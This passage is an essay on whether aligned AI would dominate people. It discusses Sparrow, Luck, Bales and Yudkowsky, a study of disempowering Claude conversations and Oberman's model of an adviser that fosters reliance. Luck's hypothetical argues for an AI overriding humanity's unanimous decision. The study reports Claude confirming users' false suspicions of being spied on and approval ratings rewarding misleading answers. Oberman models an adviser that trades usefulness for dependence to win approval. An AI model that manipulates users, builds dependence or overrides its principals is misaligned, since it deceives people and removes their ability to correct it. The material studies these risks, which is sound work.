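Laws interfere with people too, but they don't have to dominate them. Citizens of a democracy can argue against a tax, challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it. Power is compatible with freedom only if it is, in Sparrow's phrase, "hostage to reason", which means that those who hold it must listen to people, and people must be able to stop them if they fail to give convincing reasons. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be listening to them, but they still couldn't stop it.

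English wives were once in a similar position. Until 1870, a husband generally owned whatever his wife earned. A woman with a kind husband might spend her wages as she liked, but only because he let her. In 1869 John Stuart Mill answered those who pointed to kind husbands by saying that the law has to provide for bad ones. His reply is much weaker if AI is reliably aligned, because no AI system would then be the equivalent of a bad husband.

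Sparrow has other reasons for thinking domination is bad. People under a powerful master try to please him, worry that their luck will run out, and find it hard to make plans. Free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, which Pettit calls the eyeball test. But people who knew an AI was reliable would have no reason to fear or flatter it. The only remaining objection would be that it could interfere if it wanted to, and people disagree about whether that is bad by itself.

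In practice people probably wouldn't know whether the AI systems were aligned, just as Cotra's eight-year-old heir can't tell whether he has hired a saint, so the fear and flattery would come back.

Sparrow accepts that an AI would not dominate people if it were designed so that it could never want to act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superhuman AI. Even if they could, the AI might be mistaken about what people's interests were, and nobody could correct it.

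### Would God dominate us too?

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument works equally well against God. God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. He would be a dictator even if he were benevolent, and he would fail the eyeball test by an even wider margin than an AI. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should apparently hope that God doesn't exist, and people who would be glad if God existed must reject one of its premises.

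Luck rejects the assumption that people should want as much freedom as possible, and argues against it by comparing two futures. In both, AI makes people rich and decadent, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while something can still interfere when interference is right.

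He also uses parents as an example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argued in 2021 that society couldn't remove parents' power over their children without losing things that matter more. Somebody would have to supervise everything parents did at home, and children would lose much of their intimacy with their parents. Gheaus therefore wants the least dominating way of raising children that still gives them good care.

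The comparison with God will persuade only people who would welcome God's existence. Thomas Nagel, an atheist philosopher, wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God, and suspected that many other people shared his problem with cosmic authority. Even believers can object that the God Luck describes is all-knowing and perfectly good by definition, while engineers might make mistakes in building an AI. People also have a choice about whether to build the AI, which they don't have about whether God exists.

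The two futures are harder for Sparrow to answer. He could say that a court can stop a murderer without dominating anybody, because people can contest its rulings. But in Luck's example all of humanity wants the attack, so any power that people controlled would allow it. The example shows that power beyond human control could sometimes do good, but not how often, and the same AI could also stop people from doing something right.

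Gheaus's argument gives Luck less support, because it depends on children needing care that only such powerful parents can give. Luck explicitly avoids claiming that adults need an AI in this way. He also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be fit to hold such power. He agrees with Sparrow that a friendly AI would dominate people, but they disagree about whether that could be worth accepting.

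### Many masters instead of one

Both philosophers imagine a single AI. If there were many, and one wanted to take somebody's house, the others might stop it. Bales suggests that AIs that care about people could set up institutions to limit what any of them can do to humans. People might then escape domination.

Suppose there are ten AIs, and any nine would stop the tenth from interfering with a person. No single AI can interfere at will, but all ten together still can. A slave whose two owners must agree before selling her is safer than a slave with one owner, but she is still a slave. A free citizen is different because she can start legal proceedings herself. If an official takes her house, she can sue him, the court has to hear her, and he has to obey its judgment. People would be much freer among AIs if they could bring complaints that the AIs had to answer even when they would rather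 not.

One might object that ordinary citizens also depend on other people's restraint, since a large enough majority could overpower anybody. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that this makes republican freedom impossible. One could reply that millions of strangers don't yet have power over anyone as a group, because they would first have to find one another and agree on a plan. This reply is weaker for AIs, because millions of copies of one model might agree immediately.

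If the AIs are intent-aligned, the possible masters are the people who give them orders. A woman who can switch off her own AI isn't dominated by it, but she could use it to dominate a neighbour who doesn't have one.

Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over somebody, and distinguishes it from the incapacitation and disenfranchisement that aristocrats faced when they lost power. A basketball coach has power over when her players train and where they play, but she doesn't dominate them, because they have agreed to this and it benefits them. The table shows how people could suffer one of these losses without the others.

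| Arrangement | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI carries out every vote, but could stop whenever it liked | Yes | No | Not yet |
| People can enforce their rights to their homes and savings, but AIs alone decide where civilisation goes | No | No | Yes |
| People can overrule the AIs, but couldn't feed themselves without them | No | Only if the AIs stop | No |

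While people are prospering, they are not incapacitated, but they could prosper under any of the three arrangements. The arrangement in the bottom row also works only if people can tell when they should overrule the AIs.

### How often people hand over their judgement

People already ask AI systems whether to leave their partners and what to write to their mothers. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers worked for Anthropic.

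They defined people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill or deferring to others doesn't count by itself. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered by this definition, and the researchers note that children appropriately defer to their parents.

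The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody really valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each relevant conversation on a scale from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

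In some of the worst cases, users suspected that relatives or officials were spying on them, and Claude confirmed their suspicions. In others, users asked what to say to someone they were dating and sent the answer word for word. Some regretted it and told Claude that "it wasn't me". There were signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, but they could detect these effects only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation.

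These rates are low, but people use AI a great deal. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. If everyone faced the same risk, a person who had one conversation a day would have a 24% chance of at least one such conversation in a year. The risk is probably much higher for vulnerable people and lower for everyone else. The study can't show how much the risk varies, because it didn't follow users across conversations.

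In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, while users who had acted against their values gave much lower ones. This makes sense because people can regret a message they sent, but they rarely recognise a false belief while they still hold it. A company that trained its AI on such ratings might therefore reward it for misleading people.

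The share of user-rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell why. Users may have come to trust Claude more, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The findings cover only one company's product, and a model from that company scored the conversations for disempowerment potential. Over 95% of its scores were within one level of human evaluators' scores, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

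A reliably aligned AI wouldn't tell a frightened man that his family was spying on him unless a principal wanted it to. But it could still write every message he sent to his girlfriend. If the messages expressed his values, he wouldn't count as disempowered, although he might never learn to say such things himself.

### When the user stops checking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only give advice. This seems safe because the user can always ignore the advice. In his example, a driver asks for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't find the way herself.

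Let ε be the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each round it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the latest message builds her reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser wants her approval, and she approves more of its answers the more she relies on it. In each round it can give the most useful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes her rely on it more.

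In Oberman's numerical example, a reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval now. When ε is zero, the message raises reliance by 0.01, and because reliance doesn't fade, this brings 0.01 extra units of approval in every later round. If the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, the extra approval is worth 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 0.19, which is more than the 0.1 lost, so the adviser builds reliance. At 90% it would be worth only 0.09, and the adviser would give useful answers instead. By Oberman's formula, the more patient adviser keeps building reliance for 64 rounds, until the driver follows it about 47% of the time. It then stops, because each further message would gain less approval than it loses.

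Testing the adviser before release wouldn't prevent this, because its influence starts at zero and each message looks harmless. Regularly erasing its influence can work better. If it is erased every 15 rounds, the adviser gains only 0.097 from even the first reliance-building message, less than the 0.1 it loses by sending it. If it is erased every 16 rounds, the adviser gains 0.102, so it starts building reliance. An outside limit on ε would also protect what the driver can still secure for herself, but it wouldn't undo the effects of earlier advice, and neither safeguard would restore her sense of direction.

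Oberman measures the driver's power by what she could still achieve if the adviser gave her the worst possible advice, whether or not it ever would. By this measure, which he takes from Pettit's idea of freedom, her power can fall even if the adviser is kind. In his deliberately simple model, the driver either follows a suggested turn or does what she would have done anyway. She can't infer from the turn that there is traffic ahead and work out a third route, though using advice that way might make her a better driver.

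A reliably aligned adviser wouldn't build reliance just to win approval, unless its principal wanted that. But the driver might stop checking anyway, for good reason. Suppose checking a route takes two minutes, and one route in a thousand is wrong and delays her by an hour. If she doesn't check, she loses an average of only 3.6 seconds per trip. The better the adviser is, the less sense it makes to check, so she would be slow to notice if its maker later changed whose interests it served.

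### Growing up beside greater minds

Children stop depending on their parents by growing up, and perhaps adults could stop depending on AIs in a similar way if technology made them more intelligent. Yudkowsky hopes for this in his blog post *Amputation of Destiny*, which discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. The Culture's human citizens live in perfect health and comfort for about four hundred years, and superhuman AIs called Minds run their ships and cities.

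Yudkowsky's main objection is that humans need to be needed, and the Minds don't need them. The Culture's citizens find meaning in helping less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do that better and faster. He asks readers whether they would want new superintelligent beings around if they could have the same health, wealth and prospects without them. He would rather let people become more intelligent gradually and then decide what other minds to create. He would start with an AI that had no experiences, so that it could help people without replacing them as the main characters.

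One commenter replied that humans need the Minds to protect them from people who would seize power. Another pointed out that people would want to grow at different speeds. At least one person would probably want to become a Mind at once, and it would be strange to hold her back because her neighbours weren't ready. But if nobody held her back, the neighbours might end up depending on her instead of on AIs.

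Adults might also need AIs to provide the enhancement, whereas a child grows without needing her parents' permission. AIs could keep improving too, so people might never catch up. But by Locke's standard, they would only have to understand enough to judge what the AIs were doing.

Many people might be happy to live among Minds even if they never caught up. Luck quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be the family pet. Most people have never been the best in the world at anything, and they don't feel robbed of their destiny. Millions of people still enjoy chess, though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. However, players don't let each other use computers during a game. One of the remedies Yudkowsky proposes is likewise to keep superhuman minds off the field where people are playing.

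### Leaving some choices to people

An AI could also protect people's judgement by helping them use it. If a woman asked whether to leave her husband, it could help her work out what she wanted from a marriage before it gave an opinion. This is close to what Gopnik means by care. But the ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that many users would prefer a direct answer. And a woman whose husband was beating her would need help before she was asked to reflect on her marriage. People could choose in advance which decisions they wanted to work through themselves. An intent-aligned AI would respect that choice, at least until they told it not to.

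Governments could also reserve some decisions for people, such as verdicts in criminal trials or changes to the constitution. This could do harm. If juries got five verdicts in a hundred wrong and AIs only one, keeping juries would mean four more wrong verdicts per hundred trials, which would hurt defendants or victims. It is easier to reserve decisions that, if wrong, mostly harm the people who make them, such as what a town builds in its main square.

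But if AIs decided everything important, the decisions reserved for people would be like letting a two-year-old choose between a red cup and a blue one. Yudkowsky objects to giving people such minor roles just to make their lives feel meaningful. People would also have to be able to defend their right to decide, because if the AIs could take the town square back whenever they liked, the town would be deciding only with their permission.

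Somebody could understand all this and still choose to let AIs look after her. Sparrow himself accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But if nobody could reverse the arrangement, she would also be choosing for people who weren't born yet. Later in the *Second Treatise*, Locke wrote that a father can't bind his children by his promises. The arrangement would be easier to defend if each generation could take decisions back from the AIs, which would require some people to keep practising making those decisions.
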